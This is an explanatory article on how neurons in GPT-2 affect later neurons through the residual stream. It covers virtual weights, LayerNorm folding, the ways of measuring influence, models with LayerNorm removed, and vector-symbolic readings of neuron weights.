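# How neurons in GPT-2 influence later neurons through the residual stream

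## GPT-2's neurons and the residual stream

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 with the paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. It is a transformer, a neural network built from a stack of identically designed blocks, and its smallest version has 36,864 neurons in twelve blocks. Each neuron computes one number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Neurons in later blocks take their input from the same total, so an early neuron can affect a late one directly, and anyone who has the weights can calculate by how much.

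The calculation matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations. Knowing which neurons influence which others would let researchers draw the model as a graph and trace a prediction back through it. The arithmetic is easy, but tracing influence is difficult because a very large number of neurons all add to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.

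Researchers still use GPT-2 in 2026, although it is old and tiny by current standards. OpenAI published its weights, which this research requires, and the model is small enough that exhaustive analysis is fast. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores every pair of components in GPT-2 small that could pass information to each other, about 630 million pairs, in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. A model with 6.9 billion parameters takes 11 minutes. GPT-2 also comes in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so researchers can check whether a finding holds at different scales. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) use all four in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*.

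Researchers can also check new methods on GPT-2 against earlier results. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, test a new method on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", because other researchers had already traced the 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to predict "Alice". If a new method misses the connections between those heads, researchers have good reason to distrust it. Larger models may work differently, and both Wang and Chen's group repeat parts of their work on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family.

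### One token's path through GPT-2 small

The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 first looks up the last token of that sentence, "to", in a table that has one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The row holds 768 numbers, called the token embedding. A second table has a row for each position in the text, up to 1,024, and the model adds the row for this token's position to the token embedding. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at "to". Every other token in the sentence has its own stream, also 768 numbers long.

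Twelve blocks follow, each consisting of an attention layer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feedforward layer. Modular's *Transformer block*, a tutorial on building GPT-2, gives the same rule for both kinds of layer, `x = x + sublayer(layer_norm(x))`. Each layer works on a normalised copy of the stream and adds its result to the original without overwriting it.

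LayerNorm, the normalising step, subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers from each of them and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. The division makes it harder to calculate each contribution's effect exactly, because the divisor depends on everything in the stream, although it is the same for every contribution.

An attention layer has twelve heads. At every position, each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers, called a query, a key and a value. For the token "to", a head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at that position and every earlier one, divides each result by √64 = 8, and converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. It uses the weights to average the values, and a final matrix turns the 64-number average into a 768-number vector, which the head adds to the stream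 at "to". Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so GPT-2 can answer "Alice" only if heads carry some information about the names to the end of the sentence.

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It has 3,072 neurons, four for every dimension of the stream, and each neuron consists of an input vector **r** (768 weights), a bias b and an output vector **w** (768 numbers again). The neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the normalised stream and adds the bias, which gives its pre-activation:

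a = **r** · LayerNorm(**x**) + b

It passes a through a nonlinear function, GELU, and adds the following vector to the stream:

GELU(a) **w**, where GELU(a) = a Φ(a)

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a (GPT-2 uses a close approximation). When a is large and positive, Φ(a) is nearly 1 and the neuron adds about a times its output vector. When a is large and negative, the neuron adds almost nothing. When a is moderately negative, the function dips slightly below zero, to about −0.17 near a = −0.75, so the neuron adds a small negative multiple of its output vector.

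The values of **r**, b and **w** do not change after training, so the text affects only how much of its output vector a neuron adds to the stream. Following earlier work, Chen and colleagues compare this to a lookup in which the input vector is a key that the stream may or may not match, and the output vector is the value returned.

After the twelfth block, the model applies LayerNorm once more. The unembedding then takes the dot product of the result with a 768-number vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives one score per token. Softmax, the function that also produces attention weights, turns the scores into probabilities, and "Alice" should have one of the highest.

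### The stream as a sum

Since every component only adds, one can write the stream at any point as the sum of everything that components have added so far. For the vector that reaches an MLP layer, before normalisation, that means:

**x** = token embedding + position embedding + Σ head outputs + Σ GELU(a) **w** + biases

The first sum runs over all heads up to and including those in the same block, the second over all neurons in earlier blocks. The biases are constant vectors that each layer adds whatever the input. In the last block the sums cover 144 heads and 33,792 neurons. Wang gives the same decomposition in more general notation and points out that it is exact, with no approximation anywhere. (The position term does not exist in every transformer. Many newer designs supply position to the attention heads alone and keep it out of the stream, whereas a GPT-2 neuron can pick it up directly.)

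The standard way of thinking about this sum comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Each layer starts by applying a matrix to the stream, which the paper calls reading, and ends by adding a vector to it, which the paper calls writing. What a neuron in block 2 writes is still part of the sum in block 11, without the blocks in between having to pass it on, unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some neurons do this, namely those whose output vector points nearly opposite to their input vector.

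Components can share the residual stream without interfering with each other. If the input vector of a later neuron is perpendicular to the output vector of an earlier one, their dot product (the virtual weight between the two) is zero, and the earlier neuron has no direct effect on the later one however strongly it fires. Different pairs of components can therefore use different directions of the stream at the same time. Wang compares them to radio stations on different frequencies. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, also treats the stream as the main communication channel in a transformer.

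Elhage and colleagues also describe the stream as deeply linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University computer science site, accepts that the stream is a sum of layer outputs but questions how useful that fact is. If one adds a vector **v** to the stream after block 4, the stream after block 9 does not simply shift by **v**, because every layer in between receives a different input and so adds something different. The note also argues that one can write any network as such a sum, even one without residual connections, by giving the latest layer's output a weight of one and all earlier outputs a weight of zero.

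That is true, but for tracing neurons the zeros make all the difference. In a network without residual connections, a neuron in layer 2 has no direct effect on layer 11 for anyone to calculate. In GPT-2 it has one. The first half of the objection is the part to hold on to. The sum is an account of a single run. It gives the origin of each part of the stream, and it does not give what the stream would have been if one neuron had stayed silent, since the neurons after it would have behaved differently too. (The note makes a further complaint, that a normalising step after the MLP means the layer's output is not even a weighted sum of output vectors. GPT-2 has no such step. It normalises what goes into a layer and leaves what comes out alone.)

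### Which axes mean something

The activations of an MLP layer are a list of 3,072 numbers, and the residual stream is a list of 768. Elhage and colleagues argue that asking what each number stands for makes sense only for the MLP activations.

GPT-2 applies GELU to each neuron's number separately, which makes the individual neurons special axes for describing the activations. Replacing neurons 1 and 2 with their sum and difference, for instance, would preserve all the information, but the new description would no longer fit the computation, because GELU of a sum is not the sum of the GELUs. A list of numbers whose axes are special in this way has a privileged basis. This encourages features (properties of the input that the model represents, such as being in French) to line up with single neurons during training, but does not guarantee that they will.

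For the stream the argument runs the other way. Take any rotation Q of the 768-dimensional space. Apply it to every embedding and every output vector in the model, and apply it to every input vector as well, with the same treatment for the attention heads and the unembedding. Rotations preserve dot products:

(Q**r**) · (Q**w**) = **r** · **w**

Every neuron therefore receives the same pre-activation as before, and the model makes the same predictions, although all 768 coordinates of the stream have changed. Since the model works equally well however the axes are rotated, there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to represent anything. LayerNorm is a slight complication because it scales and shifts each coordinate separately. However, one can move its scales and offsets into the weights of the next layer, and subtracting the mean only removes one fixed direction, which can be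 rotated with the rest.

This argument considers the architecture but not the training. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, observe that a few stream coordinates in trained transformers reach extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the choice of axes were arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each weight and so treats the given axes as special. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion without qualifying it as tentative. de Varda and colleagues report that the stream's axes, including GPT-2's, are more meaningful than randomly rotated axes but less meaningful than the best axes one could choose.

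Whether the stream's own coordinates mean anything makes little difference to how one neuron affects another. The equation above holds for any rotation, so rotating the stream doesn't change the dot product of an output vector and an input vector. The dispute does cause some confusion over words. De Varda and colleagues call each coordinate of the stream a "neuron", while most researchers studying the insides of GPT-2 reserve that word for the hidden units of the MLP layers.

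### More writers than dimensions

The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions in it can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Halfway through the model, 18,432 neurons could already have written to the stream and another 18,432 have yet to read from it, which is 24 per dimension on each side. Elhage and colleagues calculate 100 neurons per dimension on each side of the middle of a 50-layer model. They call the stream a bottleneck because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons before and after it, and they expect this to make it unusually hard to interpret.

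This arrangement can work because high-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that although only n directions in n dimensions can be perpendicular, the number that can be *almost* perpendicular, with a cosine within some small tolerance of zero, grows exponentially with n. In a plane, five evenly spaced directions are 72 degrees apart, so neighbours already have a cosine of 0.31. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√768, or ±0.036. Tens of thousands of output vectors can therefore share the stream with overlaps of about that size, without being specially arranged. In superposition, a model uses this geometry to store more features than it has dimensions.

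However, small overlaps add up. Suppose that all vectors have length one, and that a neuron's input vector exactly matches the output vector of one upstream neuron. When the upstream neuron fires with strength 1, it contributes 1 to the pre-activation (ignoring LayerNorm, which rescales all contributions equally). Now let 20 unrelated neurons fire with the same strength in random directions. Their overlaps with the input vector typically total about √(20/768), or 0.16, which is much smaller than the signal. With 1,000 unrelated neurons, the typical total is √(1000/768), or 1.14, which is larger than the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time. The nonlinearity also helps, since a negative bias can keep a neuron's output close to zero until its input exceeds the usual noise.

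Finding out what activated a neuron in GPT-2 requires working backwards from its pre-activation. This is a single number, and in the last block nearly 34,000 terms contribute to it. The same value can come from one strong match, several hundred weak overlaps that happen to have the same sign, or a few large terms that mostly cancel. It is much harder to decide which terms count as the cause than to list them.

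An upstream neuron may not influence a later one even if their vectors are well aligned. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that when components have to share a narrow stream, a large virtual weight can join two of them that never interact on real text. When an upstream neuron does contribute, knowing that it fired may still not reveal what was in the text, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This is a large part of why some researchers now analyze features learned from the model's activations instead of neurons.

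## How one neuron's effect on another is calculated

A neuron's pre-activation is a = **r** · LayerNorm(**x**) + b, where **x** is the residual stream, the sum of the upstream components' outputs. Without LayerNorm, substituting this sum for **x** would give one term per upstream component. Folding LayerNorm's scales, offsets and centring into **r** and b leaves only division by a single number.

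In symbols,

LayerNorm(**x**) = **g** ⊙ (**x** − μ) / Z + **h**

with μ and Z for the mean and standard deviation of the stream, **g** and **h** for the learned scales and offsets, and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. (GPT-2 also adds a tiny constant to the variance so that Z can never be zero.)

The offsets are the easiest part. Their dot product with the input vector never changes, so it can join the bias: b′ = b + **r** · **h**. The scales can go into the input vector, because multiplying each coordinate of the stream by its scale gives the same dot product as multiplying the matching coordinate of **r**. Centring can go there too. Subtracting the stream's mean from every coordinate lowers its dot product with **r** ⊙ **g** by 768 times the product of the two vectors' means. Subtracting the mean of **r** ⊙ **g** from that vector instead lowers the dot product by exactly the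 same amount. So one can centre the input vector once and leave the stream as it is. If **r′** is the resulting vector, then

a = (**r′** · **x**) / Z + b′

Elhage and colleagues describe this folding in an appendix, and the interpretability software library TransformerLens has a function that does it. Multiplying GPT-2's published weights without folding gives different numbers, because the learned scales differ across coordinates.

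Now the sum can go in. If component s has activation cₛ and adds cₛ**w**ₛ to the stream, then

a = (1/Z) Σ cₛ (**r′** · **w**ₛ) + b′

Knittel and Pfister (2026) derive the formula in this form in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*. The activation cₛ is the GELU output for an upstream neuron and 1 for an embedding or bias. The vector that an attention head adds can point in a different direction on every input, so Knittel and Pfister split each head's output into its 64 coordinates. Each coordinate multiplies a fixed column of the head's final matrix, so it has a fixed output vector, like a neuron. For the last block of GPT-2 small, this gives 9,216 terms from attention heads in addition to those from neurons.

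The virtual weight V between the two components is **r′** · **w**ₛ, and the earlier component's direct contribution to the later one is cₛV/Z. This formula is exact for any single run of the model.

Elhage and colleagues define virtual weights for whole layers, as the product of one layer's output matrix and another's input matrix. For two MLP layers in GPT-2 small, this product has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million, but the two matrices together contain only half as many numbers. Training therefore cannot set each virtual weight independently, which is one reason some of them are large without being useful.

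### A worked example in four dimensions

Suppose the stream has four dimensions instead of 768, and LayerNorm's scales are all 1 and its offsets 0. An upstream neuron has the output vector (2, −2, 0, 0) and an activation of 1.5, so it adds (3, −3, 0, 0) to the stream. The rest of the stream sums to (0, 0, 1, −1). The downstream neuron has the input vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which is already centred, and a bias of 0.

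The virtual weight is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 2. The output vector has length √8 and the input vector has length 1, so the cosine between them is 2/√8, or 0.71. The whole stream, (3, −3, 1, −1), has mean zero and standard deviation Z = √(20/4) = 2.24. The upstream neuron's direct contribution is therefore 1.5 × 2 / 2.24 = 1.34. The rest of the stream contributes 0.45, so the pre-activation is 1.79.

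If the rest of the stream is ten times larger, (0, 0, 10, −10), Z rises to 7.38 and the upstream neuron's contribution drops to 0.41, even though its activation and all the weights are unchanged. Its share of the pre-activation falls from 75% to 23%, while the pre-activation itself hardly changes, from 1.79 to 1.76.

This happens because the stream always has the same length after LayerNorm has centred and divided it. That length is 2 in this example and √768, or about 27.7, in GPT-2 small. If one component adds more, all the others therefore have less influence. A neuron even has some effect on later neurons whose input vectors are perpendicular to its output vector, because it changes the Z that LayerNorm divides their inputs by.

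In GPT-2, the stream becomes unusually long at the first token of every text. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that in GPT-2 Medium its length at the first token jumps from about 500 to 3,600 early in the model, close to ten times its length at other positions. A neuron that fires equally strongly at the first token and at a later one will therefore contribute roughly a tenth as much at the first. At other positions, Z varies much less from text to text.

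Z doesn't change the ranking of inputs to a single neuron at a single token, because it divides every term equally. It does affect comparisons between tokens, or between neurons in different layers. Elhage and colleagues say the main drawback of folding is that routes through different LayerNorms are hard to compare.

Silencing the upstream neuron can lower the pre-activation by much less than the neuron's contribution, because it also changes Z. In the first version of the example, the contribution is 1.34. Without the neuron, the stream would be (0, 0, 1, −1) and Z would shrink to 0.71. Dividing by this smaller Z enlarges what remains of the stream, so the pre-activation falls by only 0.37, to 1.41. In the version with the larger stream, the difference is much smaller, with a contribution of 0.41 and a fall of 0.35. How much Z changes depends on how much of the stream's length the neuron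 supplies, and on whether its output vector points along or against the rest of the stream.

Researchers must therefore either hold Z at its value from the original run or recompute it. Knittel and Pfister hold it fixed when they replace upstream activations with averages, so only the terms of the sum change. This keeps the calculation additive but leaves out whatever influence a neuron has through Z.

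### Direct, indirect and total effects

In GPT-2 small, 11 attention layers and 10 MLP layers lie between a neuron in the first block and one in the last. An effect can pass through or skip each layer, so there are 2²¹ (about two million) possible routes, even counting each layer as a single unit. The direct contribution is the effect along the route that skips every layer. The indirect effect is everything that passes through at least one component in between, and the total effect is the result of all the routes together.

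To measure a total effect, one changes the upstream neuron's activation and lets the rest of the model recompute. For a direct effect, one keeps everything between the two neurons at its original value. (Path patching, which researchers have used to trace particular behaviours in GPT-2, lets the change travel along any chosen route.)

A neuron's direct effect on a later neuron can differ completely from its total effect. Suppose a neuron in block 2 directly adds 1.3 to the pre-activation of a neuron in block 11, and also activates a neuron in block 6 whose output lowers that pre-activation by 1.3. The direct effect is 1.3 and the total effect is zero. A graph of direct contributions would correctly include an edge from the block 2 neuron to the block 11 neuron, but using that edge alone to predict the result of an experiment would give the wrong answer.

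In very simple models, one can also work out the indirect routes from the weights. For a transformer with one block and no LayerNorm, Elhage and colleagues expand a neuron's pre-activation into a term for the current token and a term for each head. This gives tables of how much each token in the vocabulary raises or lowers the pre-activation, either directly or when a given head attends to it. The method does not extend to a chain of MLP layers, because GELU is nonlinear, so one can't multiply the weights through it. With twelve blocks, one has to run the model to find indirect effects.

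When the effect is measured by running the model, later components may compensate for the change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. On sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, three attention heads do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. The model scores that name 2.57 higher than the other one, before softmax. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

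LayerNorm alone can produce part of this compensation. As the four-dimensional example shows, removing a component changes Z, which rescales everything that remains. Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed to check whether this could explain their result, and the backup heads then stood out more clearly. Their case concerns heads, but for neurons too, a small total effect does not show that the component was doing little in the original run.

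### What each measure of influence answers

Papers on GPT-2 measure the strength of a connection between two neurons in at least six ways. The table applies these measures to the worked example, using the small and large versions of the rest of the stream. Z can change in the last two rows. The variance is calculated as if the two versions were equally common inputs.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Small rest | Large rest |
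|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | V / (length of **r′** × length of **w**) | How closely do the two directions match? | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Virtual weight | V = **r′** · **w** | How much does one unit of upstream activation add, before division by Z? | 2 | 2 |
| Direct contribution | cV / Z | How much of this pre-activation comes straight from the upstream neuron? | 1.34 | 0.41 |
| Variance of the contribution | V² Var(c/Z) | How much of the downstream neuron's variation between inputs could the upstream neuron account for? | 0.22 | 0.22 |
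| Gradient | ∂a/∂c | What would a tiny increase in the upstream activation do? | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Change under ablation | a − a without the neuron | How much lower would the pre-activation be if the upstream neuron were silent? | 0.37 | 0.35 |

In the column for the small stream, the measures do not even agree on the sign. The contribution is strongly positive, but the gradient is negative, so a slight increase in the upstream activation would lower the pre-activation. The reason is again LayerNorm. When Z can change, the gradient has two terms:

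∂a/∂c = V/Z − (a − b′) (**w** · (**x** − μ)) / (dZ²)

where d is the number of dimensions. The first term is 0.89 in the example. The second, 1.07, comes from the growth of Z. The upstream neuron already dominates the stream, and if it fires harder it pulls the stream's direction further away from the input vector.

One can compute the cosine and virtual weight for every pair of neurons from the model's weights alone, without choosing any text, but neither measure shows whether GPT-2 uses the connection. Unlike cosine, virtual weight depends on the lengths of the vectors, so a neuron with a long output vector can have a large virtual weight despite a modest cosine. Wang uses a coefficient that, for two neurons, equals the absolute value of the cosine. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether the upstream neuron excites or inhibits the downstream one.

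*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows most clearly how misleading virtual weights can be. It studies a small one-layer model whose components are tokens, learned features and output scores. The model has no LayerNorm, so there is no Z to account for. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The median size of the weights from "IN" to possible next tokens is about a third of the largest, but the median size of their effects on the model's predictions is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Removing the 70% of the model's virtual weights with the smallest effects raised the loss (the usual measure of prediction error) by only 0.01. The researchers found helpful and harmful connections at every size of virtual weight, so a simple cutoff on size would not separate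 them.

The direct contribution includes the neuron's activation, so it is specific to one token in one text. It implicitly compares that activation with zero. A neuron that contributes 1.34 at every token acts like part of the bias, so it can't explain why the downstream neuron fires at one token and not at the next. Mean ablation instead uses the neuron's average activation c̄ as the baseline. With Z fixed, it changes the pre-activation by (c − c̄)V/Z. If the upstream neuron in the example had an average activation of 1.4, the change would be only 0.09.

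The variance of the contribution addresses the same problem across a whole dataset. Knittel and Pfister use it to choose which inputs to keep when they predict a neuron's activation. It can miss rare but important effects, because the contribution of a neuron that fires on one token in a hundred thousand has a small variance, even if that neuron alone determines what happens on that token.

Gradients take little compute, because one backward pass through the model gives them for every component at once, but they describe only the effects of very small changes. Elhage and colleagues mention a case where this is misleading. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If it attends there with near certainty, a small change to the key at that position barely alters the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though the key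 is why the head attends there. GELU is similarly flat for very negative pre-activations, so a neuron in that range has almost no gradient even if a large increase in its input would activate it.

Ablation comes closest to what people usually mean by a cause, but the measured effect depends on which other components are intact. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranking scores 0.94 at identifying the eight known backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best measure that uses only the intact model scores 0.67.

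Virtual weights are a reasonable way to list possible edges in a graph of GPT-2's neurons, and contributions show which of those edges were active on a given input. Showing that the downstream neuron would have behaved differently if the upstream neuron had been changed still requires an intervention.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Z is the only part of LayerNorm that resists folding. If it were a constant, it too could go into the weights, and the direct contribution would equal the direct effect of removing a neuron. Stefan Heimersheim tried to bring this about by changing the model. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the Z of each LayerNorm in GPT-2 small with a fixed average. (This is a stronger step than holding Z at its value from the same run, because the constant is the same for every text.)

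Disabling every LayerNorm at once broke the model, and further training did not fix it. The method that worked disabled them one at a time, starting with those before the MLP layers, and trained the model briefly after each step so that it could adjust. The first token and the end-of-text token temporarily needed their own constant because Z is much larger there. The procedure used about 500 million tokens of text and took two hours on one graphics card.

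Removing LayerNorm made the model slightly worse. On web text similar to GPT-2's training data, its loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a copy that received the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. On Hellaswag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending for a passage, accuracy was 29.5% instead of 30.0%. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking a model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would raise its loss by about 0.05.

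Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2 and added a training penalty that encourages Z to be similar at every position. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) presents a later method that gradually replaces the normal computation with a fixed scaling in all the chosen LayerNorms at once. The table gives the loss on web text for Baroni and colleagues' one-at-a-time procedure and for two versions of the gradual method.

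| GPT-2 size | Extra training, LayerNorm kept | All removed, one at a time | All but the last faded out | All faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The largest gap in the table, 0.067 for GPT-2 Small, means the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on average. Baroni and colleagues found that longer training did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit. Their XL model also fails badly on a few unusual texts, which raise its average loss on the Pile, a more varied dataset, to 130, although its median loss is close to the original model's. The gradual method avoids this failure, with average losses of 2.53 and 2.65.

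Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the last LayerNorm, just before the unembedding, is harder to remove than the others. It fixes the overall scale of the output scores. Without it, training can lower the loss on tokens the model already predicts correctly by making all the scores larger, so the stream keeps growing unless an added penalty limits it. For tracing influence between neurons, the last LayerNorm can stay, because no neuron comes after it. Neuron-to-neuron contributions are already exactly additive in the version that keeps it.

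The result does not seem specific to GPT-2's exact design. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes all 25 LayerNorms from a GPT-2-scale model that replaces softmax and GELU with other functions, and the loss rises by only 0.009.

Baroni's group also measured how much holding Z fixed distorts estimates of direct effects. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, they calculated its direct effect on the score of the correct next token in two ways: with Z fixed at its original value, and with the head's output subtracted and Z recomputed. In the original model, the fixed-Z estimate was off by 49% of the average size of the true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was necessarily zero, because nothing nonlinear lies between the head and the output.

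An average error of half the effect is large for an approximation that researchers use routinely. But this figure was measured for heads acting on output scores, and it can't be assumed to apply to pairs of neurons, where the vectors have different sizes and directions. Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another, on 480 prompts like the Alice and Bob sentence. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement, and they conclude that other nonlinearities in the transformer probably cause the errors.

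Findings from these altered models may not hold for GPT-2 itself. Heimersheim leaves the question open, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution because the internals are similar but not the same. One difference they identify involves a few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have long output vectors but raise or lower the scores of all tokens about equally. Such a uniform shift doesn't change the output of softmax, so the neurons appear to do almost nothing when Z is held fixed. They mainly act by changing Z. When they fire, the final LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number, which makes the model's predictions less confident.

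In the original model, replacing the activations of three such neurons with their averages increases the loss. The same replacement has no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which is overconfident. GPT-2 can learn to work without LayerNorm with little drop in performance, but the GPT-2 that OpenAI released uses it, so a graph that contains only direct contributions leaves out the influence neurons have through LayerNorm.

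## Rebuilding a neuron's input weights from earlier outputs

A virtual weight describes one pair of neurons, and a neuron late in GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of them. A shorter description might be possible if the neuron's input vector is roughly the sum of a few upstream output vectors. We could then tell from the weights alone which upstream neurons it responds to.

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, searched GPT-2 small for such sums, using token embeddings as well as the output vectors of earlier neurons. They found good matches for most neurons in the first layer. The matches in the middle layers are much weaker, and it is unclear whether they are better than chance. Two of the four authors, Knittel and Pfister, also wrote the 2026 study that gives the formula for direct contributions.

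### Bundling and binding

Vector symbolic architectures are schemes for storing structured information in fixed-length vectors. According to *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, they form a family descended from Smolensky's 1990 work. Knittel and colleagues borrow two operations from these schemes, bundling and binding.

Bundling stores a set of items by adding their vectors. To check whether an item is in the set, one compares its vector with the sum. Suppose the items are random unit vectors in 768 dimensions. The sum of five of them has a length of about √5, so each member's cosine with the sum is about 1/√5, or 0.45. The cosine for a vector outside the set is typically about ±0.036. In a bundle of 40, each member's cosine falls to about 0.16, still more than four times the typical size for a vector outside the set.

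The residual stream is a sum, so it is a bundle in this sense. If a neuron's input vector is also a bundle, its dot product with the stream roughly equals the number of the input vector's members that are present in the stream.

Binding represents an association between two items. A bundle of "Alice", "Bob", "giver" and "receiver" does not record who gave something to whom, so the scheme needs one vector for Alice as giver and another for Bob as receiver. Smolensky's method multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which would produce 589,824 numbers for two vectors of GPT-2 small's width. Later schemes keep the length fixed, and one of them multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

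Knittel and colleagues instead treat multiplication by a matrix as binding. GPT-2's attention heads do this because a head's value and output matrices together act as one fixed matrix on whatever the head attends to. If that matrix turns the direction for "Alice" into a nearly perpendicular one, the residual stream can hold both "this token is Alice" and "an earlier token was Alice", and later neurons can respond to either. Attention heads match this scheme only approximately, because unbinding requires reversing the multiplication, and each head compresses 768 numbers into 64, so its matrix has no exact inverse.

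*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) extends the comparison by interpreting queries and keys as defining roles, values as the items that fill them, and attention weights as a soft form of unbinding. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) trains a separate network to translate a language model's internal vectors into vector symbolic encodings. This translation can be useful even if the model's own weights lack that structure, because the separate network can supply it. Knittel and colleagues' search bears more directly on the neurons because it uses GPT-2's weights unchanged.

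### How the bias turns a sum into a Boolean function

A neuron whose input vector is a sum of upstream output vectors can compute a simple logical function of the upstream neurons, and its bias determines which one. Suppose neurons A and B have perpendicular unit output vectors **w**_A and **w**_B, and each has an activation of 0 or 1. Ignoring LayerNorm, the downstream neuron's pre-activation is then:

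| Input vector | Bias | Neither active | Only A | Only B | Both | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **w**_A + **w**_B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | A OR B |
| **w**_A + **w**_B | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A AND B |
| −**w**_A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | NOT A |
| **w**_A − **w**_B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | A AND NOT B |

GELU changes gradually near zero. It turns 0.5 into 0.35 and −0.5 into −0.15, so with these weights the difference between true and false is small. Multiplying the input vector and the bias by ten makes the threshold sharp, because GELU leaves 5 almost unchanged and turns −5 into almost zero. Real upstream activations take many values besides 0 and 1, so a strongly active A could push an AND neuron above zero on its own.

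OR and AND have the same input vector in the table, so comparing directions can't distinguish them. A good match between an input vector and a sum indicates which upstream neurons matter and with which sign, but working out the function also requires the bias, the lengths of the vectors and the usual sizes of the activations.

### The search and its results

For each neuron, Knittel and colleagues rank the candidates by their cosine similarity to its input vector and greedily build a sum from the best ones. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 40 vectors from 50,000. They limit the candidates with similarity cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.1. These cut-offs still allow quite large bundles, because in an ideal bundle of equally long, perpendicular vectors, each member has a cosine of 0.1 with the sum if there are 100 members, and 0.05 if there are 400.

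The search allows only plain sums of candidates, without individual weights. If the weights could vary freely, a perfect match would prove nothing, because any 768 linearly independent vectors can be combined to produce every vector in a 768-dimensional space exactly, even a list of random numbers, and the vocabulary alone provides about 50,000 candidates.

In the first layer, over 80% of neurons reach a cosine similarity of 0.5 with their sum. No neurons come before this layer, so these sums contain no neuron outputs. In the middle layers, only 30–50% of neurons reach 0.3, and most of these sums use up to 40 vectors.

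Wang's results for the token embedding seem to point the other way. In layer 0 (the first layer), the share of neurons coupled to the embedding more strongly than chance is only 8 percentage points larger than the share coupled more weakly, compared with 88 points in layer 11. However, his coefficient compares a neuron with the whole embedding table. If a neuron has a cosine of 0.3 with five tokens and is unrelated to the other 50,000, the five matches would add less than 1% to the value expected by chance. Knittel and colleagues' search would find those five tokens. First-layer neurons could therefore respond to small groups of tokens, while late neurons respond more to directions that many tokens share.

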